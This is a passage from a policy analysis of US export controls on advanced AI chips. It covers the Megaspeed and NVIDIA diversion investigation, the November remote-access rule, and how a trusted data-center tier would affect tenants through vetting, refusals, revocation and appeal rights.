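| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its monitoring turns up suspicious activity | Department of Justice |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs start their own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Department of Justice |
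| June 2025 | NVIDIA puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | Department of Justice |
| June 24, 2025 | BIS carries out a check at Megaspeed; Singapore police interview its chief executive, Alice Huang, and impound her passport | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records | Stanciuc |
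| Late 2025 | The Commerce investigation halts and the case moves to the Justice Department | Slashdot |
| February 2026 | Singapore police find insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed offenses over the declarations, but warn her for giving them inaccurate information and bar her from returning | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List | Liang |

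None of the known signals came from chip tracking. Commerce cites its own monitoring, and Singapore's investigation began with a tip-off, as its home affairs minister explained (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*).

The United States describes the June 2025 check as an end-use check that BIS agents made with Singaporean law enforcement, while Singapore describes it as a voluntary check by BIS. Singapore says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from the check. It had therefore been investigating the company for about four months without knowing that the United States was doing the same. Neither government's statement gives the results of the check.

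Singapore's police wanted to know whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. They couldn't rely on the companies' declarations, so they asked other governments for records. They also wanted information from Super Micro, which they said cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore first asked American officials for help in July 2025 and had received little by November 2026. An American headquarters makes a company easier for American investigators to reach, but it may not help their foreign partners much.

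Location checks could have helped answer the question, but only for machines that were online, and some of Megaspeed's hardware was apparently in warehouses.

### A supplier checks its customer

The results of NVIDIA's own inquiries were not reassuring. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had found the missing hardware after checking more warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. NVIDIA had told Washington that it visited eight data center operators. Two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

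Bloomberg also found that NVIDIA had given US officials an incomplete count of the chips that Megaspeed bought through NVIDIA's hardware partners. The count was 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc, who had not verified the reports independently. If that is right, the shortfall equals more than a third of all the chips Megaspeed reportedly acquired. The independent list that auditors need would therefore have to draw on records from server makers and resellers as well as the chipmaker.

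NVIDIA says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has kept the ban in place, except for parts and replacement components that Commerce allowed. The November imports don't necessarily contradict this, since the chips could have come from server makers or resellers. The chips were probably not old stock, though, because the GB300 began reaching customers only in mid-2025. A supplier's ban evidently doesn't stop a determined buyer from getting chips elsewhere. The government could have restricted sales by those other sellers by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but it didn't for another year.

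Megaspeed was also still an official NVIDIA Cloud Partner in November 2026, about 17 months after the ban. NVIDIA no longer trusted the company enough to sell to it, but a data center owner who looked it up would have found it in good standing. C-TPAT similarly kept the wrong status on a member's account.

NVIDIA also had a conflict of interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and the board soon reinstated him. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, and China denies that she was involved in espionage. Even without that relationship, NVIDIA would have had a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to judge Megaspeed favorably. Suppliers can contribute useful records to vetting decisions but shouldn't make them.

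### The halted inquiry and the accounts of those involved

According to the Times report that Slashdot quotes, the Commerce investigation stopped after NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask about it. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given NVIDIA permission to contact them. The agents were alarmed to see their superior's name, and officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any suspicion of interference.

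Other accounts emphasize the email less. The joint statement describes the transfer as a step that followed the June 2025 check. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department. These explanations could all be true. Senator Maria Cantwell has accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

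The pause mattered because BIS can restrict a company on much less evidence than prosecutors need for a conviction. When BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed now needs a license for every item subject to US export rules, and BIS will presumptively deny its applications. The End-User Review Committee, which also handles VEU applications, made the decision two weeks after the press reported on the halted inquiry, so publicity may have mattered as much as new evidence.

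The listing also covered a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. Chinese financing alone doesn't prove diversion, because until November 2026 a Chinese company could often lawfully pay for chips in Malaysia and use them remotely.

NVIDIA's defense is that nobody formally warned it. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and BIS had not sent NVIDIA an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson described the sales ban as voluntary. But Commerce investigators had asked for NVIDIA's sales records a month before the ban, a fairly strong sign of official concern. According to the House committee's Republican majority, Jensen Huang could not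 recall or did not know what due diligence NVIDIA had done on Megaspeed when he was interviewed on December 1, 2026.

His written account changed that week. On December 1 he wrote that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, he wrote for the Senate, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the second statement could still be true if Megaspeed were found to have diverted chips.

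Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it cooperated with American inspections. It has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A thorough count would be useful, but Megaspeed chose the firm, and a count in late 2026 can't show where the chips were in 2025.

No charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA had been reported by November 11. On December 1 EconoTimes wrote that authorities had not established an export control violation. The criminal investigation was still open on December 3, and Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

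### Where the time went

Commerce opened its investigation by the end of 2024. BIS visited in June 2025, at least 175 days later, and the Entity List decision came 517 days after that. The process took at least 692 days in total, and Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of chips in one month of that period.

A 30-day grace period would have lengthened this by less than 5 percent. Because a grace period only postpones the review, a supporter of alert discounts could reasonably argue that the order in which analysts open alerts matters less than what officials do afterwards. That argument doesn't work for a higher threshold or for closing alerts on the operator's attestation, because the investigation might then never begin.

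Long investigations also depend on old records. If a company had been using NVIDIA's tracking service with its default settings in June 2025, the readings from the week of a BIS visit would have been deleted by the end of June 2026, almost five months before a decision like the one on Megaspeed. BIS should be able to stop the deletion of an operator's records as soon as it opens a case.

Much of the delay arose because the available remedies were severe. Putting a company on the Entity List can ruin it, so officials want solid evidence and the agreement of several agencies, and prosecutors may ask them to wait. Returning a trusted operator's alerts to normal priority is a much smaller step. An honest operator would have to answer some extra questions, and its customers would not notice. BIS could restore normal priority on the day it opened an inquiry, without a committee vote or public announcement,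 and could first review the records it already held to avoid alerting the operator. If BIS adopts an alert discount, it should make the discount this easy to suspend.

### Inspectors and dummy servers

Inspections can make matters worse if someone deceives the inspectors. In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that they conspired to sell servers worth billions of dollars to buyers in China. Besides the dummy servers mentioned earlier, the alleged concealment included using hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026). These are allegations against individuals. If they are true, an inspector who counted machines and read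 labels would have left more confident in the site, and an official might then have paid less attention to the next warning about it. The co-founder was also a board member and senior vice president. The threat of revocation relies on executives to watch their staff, so it does not help if an executive is diverting the servers. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Senator Tim Scott asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight," according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

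### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

None of these cases is a proven diversion by a company with government trusted status. This is only weak evidence that VEU status works, because the record covers a small number of companies.

Suppose BIS gives ten data center operators trusted status and finds no diversions in the first year. If each operator had a 26 percent chance of a diversion that year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance (0.74 to the tenth power) that none of the ten had one. By the usual statistical standard, then, a clean first year can't rule out a risk of about one in four per operator. That assumes BIS would notice every diversion. If it noticed only half, the clean record would be compatible with a risk of 52 percent.

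Counting known failures doesn't give a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Three known cases could mean six in total if investigators find half of them, or 300 if they find one in a hundred. The known cases also aren't typical, because a company that buys $4.6 billion of hardware attracts journalists and senators, while one that loses 40 chips probably won't. Critics and supporters of trusted status therefore can't use either Megaspeed or the lack of proven VEU cases to show how often large operators divert chips.

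A single case can show that a weakness exists, which is enough to justify an inexpensive remedy. BIS can compare suppliers' sales figures with those of server makers before it knows how often suppliers undercount, and it can require one successful unannounced visit as a condition of the discount before it knows how often host governments obstruct visits.

The size of the discount, however, depends on how many of the trusted operators' chips go missing. BIS would learn this number much faster from random counts of chips than from waiting years for scandals at ten companies.

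## What trusted status does to tenants

BIS can learn from a chip count how many chips are missing, but not who is using the rest. Location checks don't detect remote access either. Megaspeed, for example, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*.

Renting chips this way was usually lawful until November 2026. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS now limits these rentals by holding chip suppliers and data centers responsible for who uses the chips.

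All operators, trusted or not, therefore have to question their customers. Trusted status would give operators more to lose if they misjudged a customer, and honest tenants could bear some of the burden.

### Earlier steps toward customer checks

BIS controlled purchases by Chinese companies abroad well before it controlled rentals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, even if the company is elsewhere. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore needed a license to buy 1,000 chips for a data center in Johor, but it could usually rent the same number in the same building without one.

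In January 2026 BIS began to make chip owners responsible for their users, but only for sales of certain chips to China. It agreed to consider applications for these sales case by case. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that approval depended partly on the exporter requiring the final recipient to screen its customers, so that unauthorized third parties could not use the chips remotely.

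BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied even though BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. It also told "bona fide" data center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator. A tenant could keep working under this arrangement but had no end date to plan around.

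### The remote-access control

The November rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments. A supplier now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center providing significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement applies to data centers anywhere, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

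Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out, so a supplier can't protect itself by never asking who the customers are. The control also covers indirect access, so an operator has to think about resellers as well as the companies that sign its contracts.

The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, without the speedup for data with many zeros, so its TPP is about 15,830. The threshold equals about 758 H100s, which would cost about $30 million at $40,000 each. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the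 threshold.

The threshold applies to the computing power that goes to the restricted customers, so a site with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a license under this section. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes the threshold as low enough to cover almost any AI data center. Most AI data centers are large enough to exceed it, but the share they rent to restricted customers may not be.

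How to count several customers is less clear. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would be under the limit individually but over it together, so a cautious operator would add them up.

An operator may also have to add up the chips a customer uses at different sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese customer used 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total of 800 would exceed the limit. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. A tenant could then lose access to some of the operator's sites or be unable to move work between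 them.

The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center in Jakarta buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the rental needs a license even though no chip has moved. The license must be held by whoever provides the access, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else. This includes parties that had no role in the original purchase, so the requirement could apply to a tenant that owns chips and rents out time on them.

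Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a license. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments, so a company that rented chips in good faith in 2025 can't be certain that BIS considers its arrangement lawful.

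BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s to recommend shoes, but its operator would need to get a license before the retailer could use the same chips to train a large language model.

None of this depends on where a chip is, so a clean location record isn't evidence that an operator complies with section 744.24. An operator could deserve trust about its hardware but very little about its customers.

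### Identity, ownership and monitoring

Tenants already face more questions about who they are. The November remote-access rule requires data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies. Faisal reported that NVIDIA, as a commercial policy, has begun to demand customer lists from neoclouds before supplying them. Neither demand results from trusted status, but it is reasonable to infer that a trusted tier would add to them, much as the VEU application required data centers to list their customers.

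Lawyers had been recommending similar checks since the May guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to investigate ultimate beneficial ownership, meaning the owners at the top of any chain of holding companies. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* told them to identify a customer's parent and headquarters before shipping.

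The burden will vary a lot between tenants. A Singaporean startup with two founders and one investor could answer in an afternoon. If a Chinese fund owned 30 percent of it, the startup might still be free to rent as many chips as it liked, because the license requirement depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. But it would have to show its ownership records to prove this. A company owned by several private funds might not be able to get the names of the funds' investors.

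Some tenants may also be legally unable to hand over the information. BIS's Affiliates Rule extends restrictions on listed companies to businesses they own at least half of. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a tenant and another owned 25 percent, an operator would have to notice both stakes and add them together. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026), written in August before the rule's planned return in November, warned that no commercial screening tool could combine ownership across lists. It added that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data BIS wanted.

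Monitoring how tenants use the chips would be more intrusive. The operator's billing system already records how many chips each tenant rents, which is enough to check the 12-million-point threshold. The exception for recommender systems is harder to check because the operator needs to know what the chips are doing. Power use and network traffic might show that a tenant is training a large model, but recommender systems can be large models too. To be sure, the operator might have to inspect the tenant's software, which could be its most valuable trade secret.

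The case for expecting this kind of monitoring is based on reasoning about incentives. An operator that could lose its status over a false description of a workload would want to check it, while one worried about losing customers would rather accept a signed statement. Hyperscalers could probably insist on more access than neoclouds, because a tenant that already keeps its data and software with a large cloud company can't easily leave.

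### Refusing lawful customers

An operator can avoid these questions by turning away tenants likely to prompt them. Some direct evidence suggests this is happening, although suppliers seem to be driving it. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers of NVIDIA chips have told neoclouds they won't supply those that rent any capacity to Chinese companies.

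That is much stricter than the rule. A Chinese retailer renting 50 H100s for product recommendations would be far below the threshold and also fall under the exception, but a neocloud that accepted its business could still lose access to new chips.

A small customer is rarely worth even a small risk of that kind. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 50 H100s bring in about $876,000 a year. If the neocloud makes $200,000 of profit on that and would lose $40 million by being cut off from new chips, it should refuse the customer if it thinks the chance of being cut off is more than 0.5 percent. For the same profit, an operator whose trusted status is worth $500 million should refuse if it thinks the chance of losing that status is more than 0.04 percent, and paperwork could hardly ever show that the risk is that low.

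The more valuable trusted status is, the more the threat of losing it deters an operator from diverting chips. But a more valuable status also gives the operator more reason to refuse lawful tenants who look even slightly risky, which is a problem for supporters of a trusted tier. For example, every trusted operator might turn away a startup in Singapore with Chinese founders, even though the founders' nationality doesn't bring it under section 744.24.

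Banks offer a partial analogy. As penalties for failing to prevent money laundering grew, many banks closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, including money-transfer companies and charities working in conflict zones, without finding that each one had done anything wrong. This is known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, a large money-transfer company serving Somalia. Dahabshiil won a court order that delayed the closure.

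The reasoning is the same in both industries. A bank might earn a few thousand dollars from an account that could expose it to an enormous fine. But we can't use banking to estimate how many tenants cloud companies would refuse. A business can't operate for long without a bank account, whereas it can often rent older chips or find another cloud provider. Cloud companies also compete for large customers that many banks would have been happy to lose. The analogy is most useful as a warning that customers refused by careful operators may end up with careless ones, leaving BIS knowing less about them.

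Lenders now treat some data centers in much the same way. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that banks and funds have slowed or paused financing for projects that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans totaling $7.8 billion face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although there were no reports of canceled deals. Banks are also asking for export-control clauses before they lend.

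An operator that depends on its Chinese tenants can't simply refuse them. DayOne, a Singapore-based data center company expanding in Johor, received 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer. Reuters believes that customer is ByteDance, according to the Korean news report *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asia's capacity between 32 and 63 percent. That range is too wide for a good estimate of how many tenants are at risk, but even 32 percent is a large share.

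If DayOne or a similar operator lost its main tenant, its other tenants could suffer too. It would still have to pay for its buildings, electricity connections and debt, so it might raise prices or delay an expansion that other customers were counting on.

### When the operator loses its status

Revoking an operator's trusted status could hurt tenants that had nothing to do with the cause. The effect would depend on which privilege the operator lost. If BIS stopped discounting the operator's alerts, it would only ask more questions. Losing easier licensing could stop the operator from adding chips, which would matter a great deal to a tenant that planned to expand. Existing service would normally continue unless BIS also restricted the use or repair of installed chips.

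A bank in Jakarta might rent 200 chips at a trusted data center and have a contract to rent another 800 next year. If the operator lost its trusted status because another tenant had deceived it, the bank could keep its 200 chips but might have to wait months for the other 800. It could look for those 800 elsewhere, but splitting its work between two operators might be slow and expensive.

No data center operator is known to have lost VEU status, so this analysis is mostly inference. The closest analogy is the chip plants that lost their status in 2025 and kept running on annual licenses, largely because they were too important to close. A neocloud with 3,000 chips could not count on the same treatment.

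The November rule is more direct evidence that a change in BIS policy can put existing service at risk. If a data center above the threshold doesn't get a license by February 17, 2027, it must either stop serving its Chinese customers at that level or risk export restrictions. Those restrictions could prevent it from buying chips for any of its tenants, including those with no connection to China.

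A tenant moving away with 5 petabytes of data would need about 46 days to copy it over a dedicated 10-gigabit-per-second connection, even if the connection ran at full speed the whole time. The tenant would also have to find chips, adapt its software and test everything. Thirty days' notice would not be enough for that tenant, and 90 days would be tight if many others were searching for chips at the same time.

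Standard cloud contracts give tenants little protection here. They typically make the customer responsible for complying with export law when using the service, and they let the provider suspend a customer quickly if its use could create legal liability. The Amazon Web Services customer agreement has long allowed Amazon to suspend a customer immediately upon notice in such cases, and to terminate the agreement to comply with the law or a government request. Amazon's uptime commitments exclude interruptions caused by a suspension under the agreement, so the tenant would not normally receive service credits.

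Those terms mainly cover customer misconduct and government orders. They provide much less for cases where an operator loses a privilege through its own fault and can no longer expand. A large tenant could negotiate for a right to leave early, a refund of any advance payment, or help moving its data, but a startup that accepts the standard terms online probably couldn't.

### A tenant's own chips in a trusted building

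Alerts are harder to attribute when tenants own their chips. If a tenant's chip goes silent in a trusted operator's building, the operator's reputation could lead BIS to give the alert too little weight. If many of the tenant's chips are missing, BIS could wrongly blame the operator and its other tenants.

Both errors can happen at once. In the invented figures from the earlier alert-priority example, trusted operators lost one chip in 100,000 each month and ordinary operators lost one in 200. A building might hold 98,000 chips that belong to a trusted operator and 2,000 that belong to a tenant with the ordinary rate of loss.

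| | Operator's chips | Tenant's chips | Whole building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Real alerts per month | 0.8 | 8 | 8.8 |
| False alerts per month | 490 | 40 | 530 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.16% | 17% | 1.6% |

If BIS looked only at the building, it would underestimate how suspicious the tenant's alerts are by a factor of ten and overestimate how suspicious the operator's are by the same factor. It would investigate the tenant too little and might reduce the operator's status because of losses the operator did not cause.

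However, BIS can't determine who is responsible from ownership alone. Data center operators often provide technicians who replace parts for tenants that have no staff nearby. If one of those technicians steals a tenant's chip, an alert listed under the tenant's name could damage an honest company. BIS would need to know who owned the chip, who had physical access to it, and who last handled it.

This problem follows from how data centers work, and there is no direct evidence yet of how BIS would handle it. CBP's incident log, which lists C-TPAT members before anyone has established fault, is a fair analogy. A tenant listed in a similar log might lose business long before being cleared.

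### Delay and cost at smaller operators

If BIS moves analysts from trusted operators to the rest, the rest will face closer scrutiny. That is the purpose of the arrangement, and it will catch more diversion if those operators are riskier. But their honest tenants will face closer scrutiny too.

The added paperwork would probably be cheap. In the invented figures, the ordinary group had 50,000 chips and 1,195 alerts a month. If the operator's staff spent half a day on each alert, they would spend about 48 times as much time per chip as trusted operators whose alerts BIS reviewed only one time in ten. At $400 per working day, their time would cost less than $5 per chip each month, while a chip that rents for $2 an hour brings in about $1,460.

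Delay could cost far more. If a license or a supplier's review held up 1,000 chips for three months, the operator would lose about $4.4 million in rent. Its tenants would have to wait or move to a competitor, perhaps a US-headquartered one exempt from the five-country license requirement. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption requires monthly reports, which are a minor cost for a large company.

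Direct evidence shows that smaller operators already carry extra burdens. NVIDIA's tracking requirement applies to foreign neoclouds, its sellers are reportedly restricting which customers neoclouds can serve, and lenders are delaying funding for some operators in Southeast Asia. An alert discount caused none of these burdens. The prediction that a discount would add to them is an inference, supported by the customs analogy, since CBP designed C-TPAT partly to free its officers to inspect non-members.

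Smaller operators may be able to limit the damage by keeping repair records in a standard format, sharing the cost of an independent auditor, or specializing in tenants whose ownership is easy to check. Specializing would protect the operator but leave other tenants with fewer data centers to choose from.

### Cover for bad tenants and benefits for honest ones

A dishonest tenant could benefit from a trusted operator's reputation. If BIS investigated one in ten alerts from the whole building, a tenant that sold one of its own chips would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding investigation. The lighter scrutiny that BIS intended for the operator's well-documented repairs would also apply to a tenant it had never vetted.

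A tenant that only wanted remote access wouldn't set off a location alert anyway. A Chinese company might use a front company in another country to rent 2,000 H100s from a hyperscaler. BIS might assume that the hyperscaler had checked its customers well, and the hyperscaler might assume that a company with clean ownership papers was genuine. The airport model, in which a trusted traveler is tricked, is an analogy, so it supports the existence of this weakness but can't show how often this would happen.

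Restricted companies may not need to lie. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, it would have 7,000 H100s without any data center exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across ten distant sites would be difficult, and connecting the sites closely might make them "linked data centers". Running finished models for customers would be much easier to divide among the sites. An operator can't see what its tenants rent elsewhere. Only BIS or a body that received usage reports from all ten operators could calculate the total.

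Honest tenants would benefit from fewer interruptions. Large training runs often need all their chips to work together, so taking one machine offline for inspection can force the whole run back to its last saved copy. A tenant with 5,000 chips would have about 25 false alerts a month at the trusted group's assumed rate of 0.5 percent. If one investigation in five required taking a machine offline and each interruption set the run back two hours, investigating every alert would cost the tenant about $100,000 a month in rented time. Investigating a tenth of them would reduce that to about $10,000.

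This benefit is also an inference, and the figures depend on how often inspections interrupt work. An operator could avoid most of the loss by waiting for a scheduled pause before opening a machine. BIS might also clear many alerts from repair records alone, which would spare the tenant an interruption without giving a thief a 90 percent chance of escape.

### Protecting tenants

Setting alert priority by tenant would address several of these problems. BIS could record each chip's owner, the building operator and the company that maintains the chip, and lower the priority of the chip's alerts only if it had vetted the parties able to remove it. Alerts about an unvetted tenant's chips would keep ordinary priority even in a trusted building. This would require an accurate register, but an auditor would need one anyway.

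BIS could also let tenants use the same vetting with more than one operator. An accredited checker could examine a tenant's ownership once, update the result when the ownership changed, and tell each operator only whether the tenant had passed. A startup would then not have to send its investor records to six cloud companies. This might ease the conflict with privacy law, though the checker would still need a lawful way to collect the information. But a front company that fooled the checker would be accepted by every operator that relied on it.

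BIS could discourage blanket refusals, such as rejecting every customer with a Chinese investor, by judging operators on the quality of their checks. An operator that followed a published procedure, kept the evidence and promptly reported any deception could keep its status even if a tenant fooled it. Some operators might complete the procedure without caring about the answers, so BIS would have to test them occasionally, for example by having investigators pose as suspicious customers.

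Notice is harder to design because telling every tenant in a building that the operator is under investigation would give a thief time to hide the evidence. BIS could first order that no chips leave the building and enforce the order with location checks and visits, while tenants continued to use the machines. It could tell tenants about a planned change to their service without giving the reason. Tenants could then move their data but not their hardware, and moving data is usually harmless.

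The length of a transition should depend on what the tenant is losing. A tenant only waiting for new chips needs a prompt decision on whether they will come, while one about to lose existing service needs time to move. The 46-day copying example suggests that 90 days is a more realistic minimum for a move than 30. The November rule gives existing services 90 days to get a license and conditionally allows 30 days for qualifying shipments already in transit. BIS could write similar terms into a trusted tier before any operator loses status, so that operators could include them in their contracts. The terms would need an exception for a tenant suspected of diverting chips.

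A tenant should also be able to challenge a mistake. BIS's general appeals procedure is open to people directly and adversely affected by one of its administrative actions. An operator that lost its trusted status would have a strong claim to use it, but a tenant might have trouble showing that the loss affected it directly. If the operator itself chose to refuse or suspend the tenant, there would be no BIS action to appeal, and the tenant would have to rely on its contract. BIS could require trusted operators to give refused customers a reason where the law allows, accept new evidence, and have a different person review the decision within, say, ten working days. That might give the Singaporean startup with Chinese founders enough time to produce a share register and keep its place in the queue for chips.
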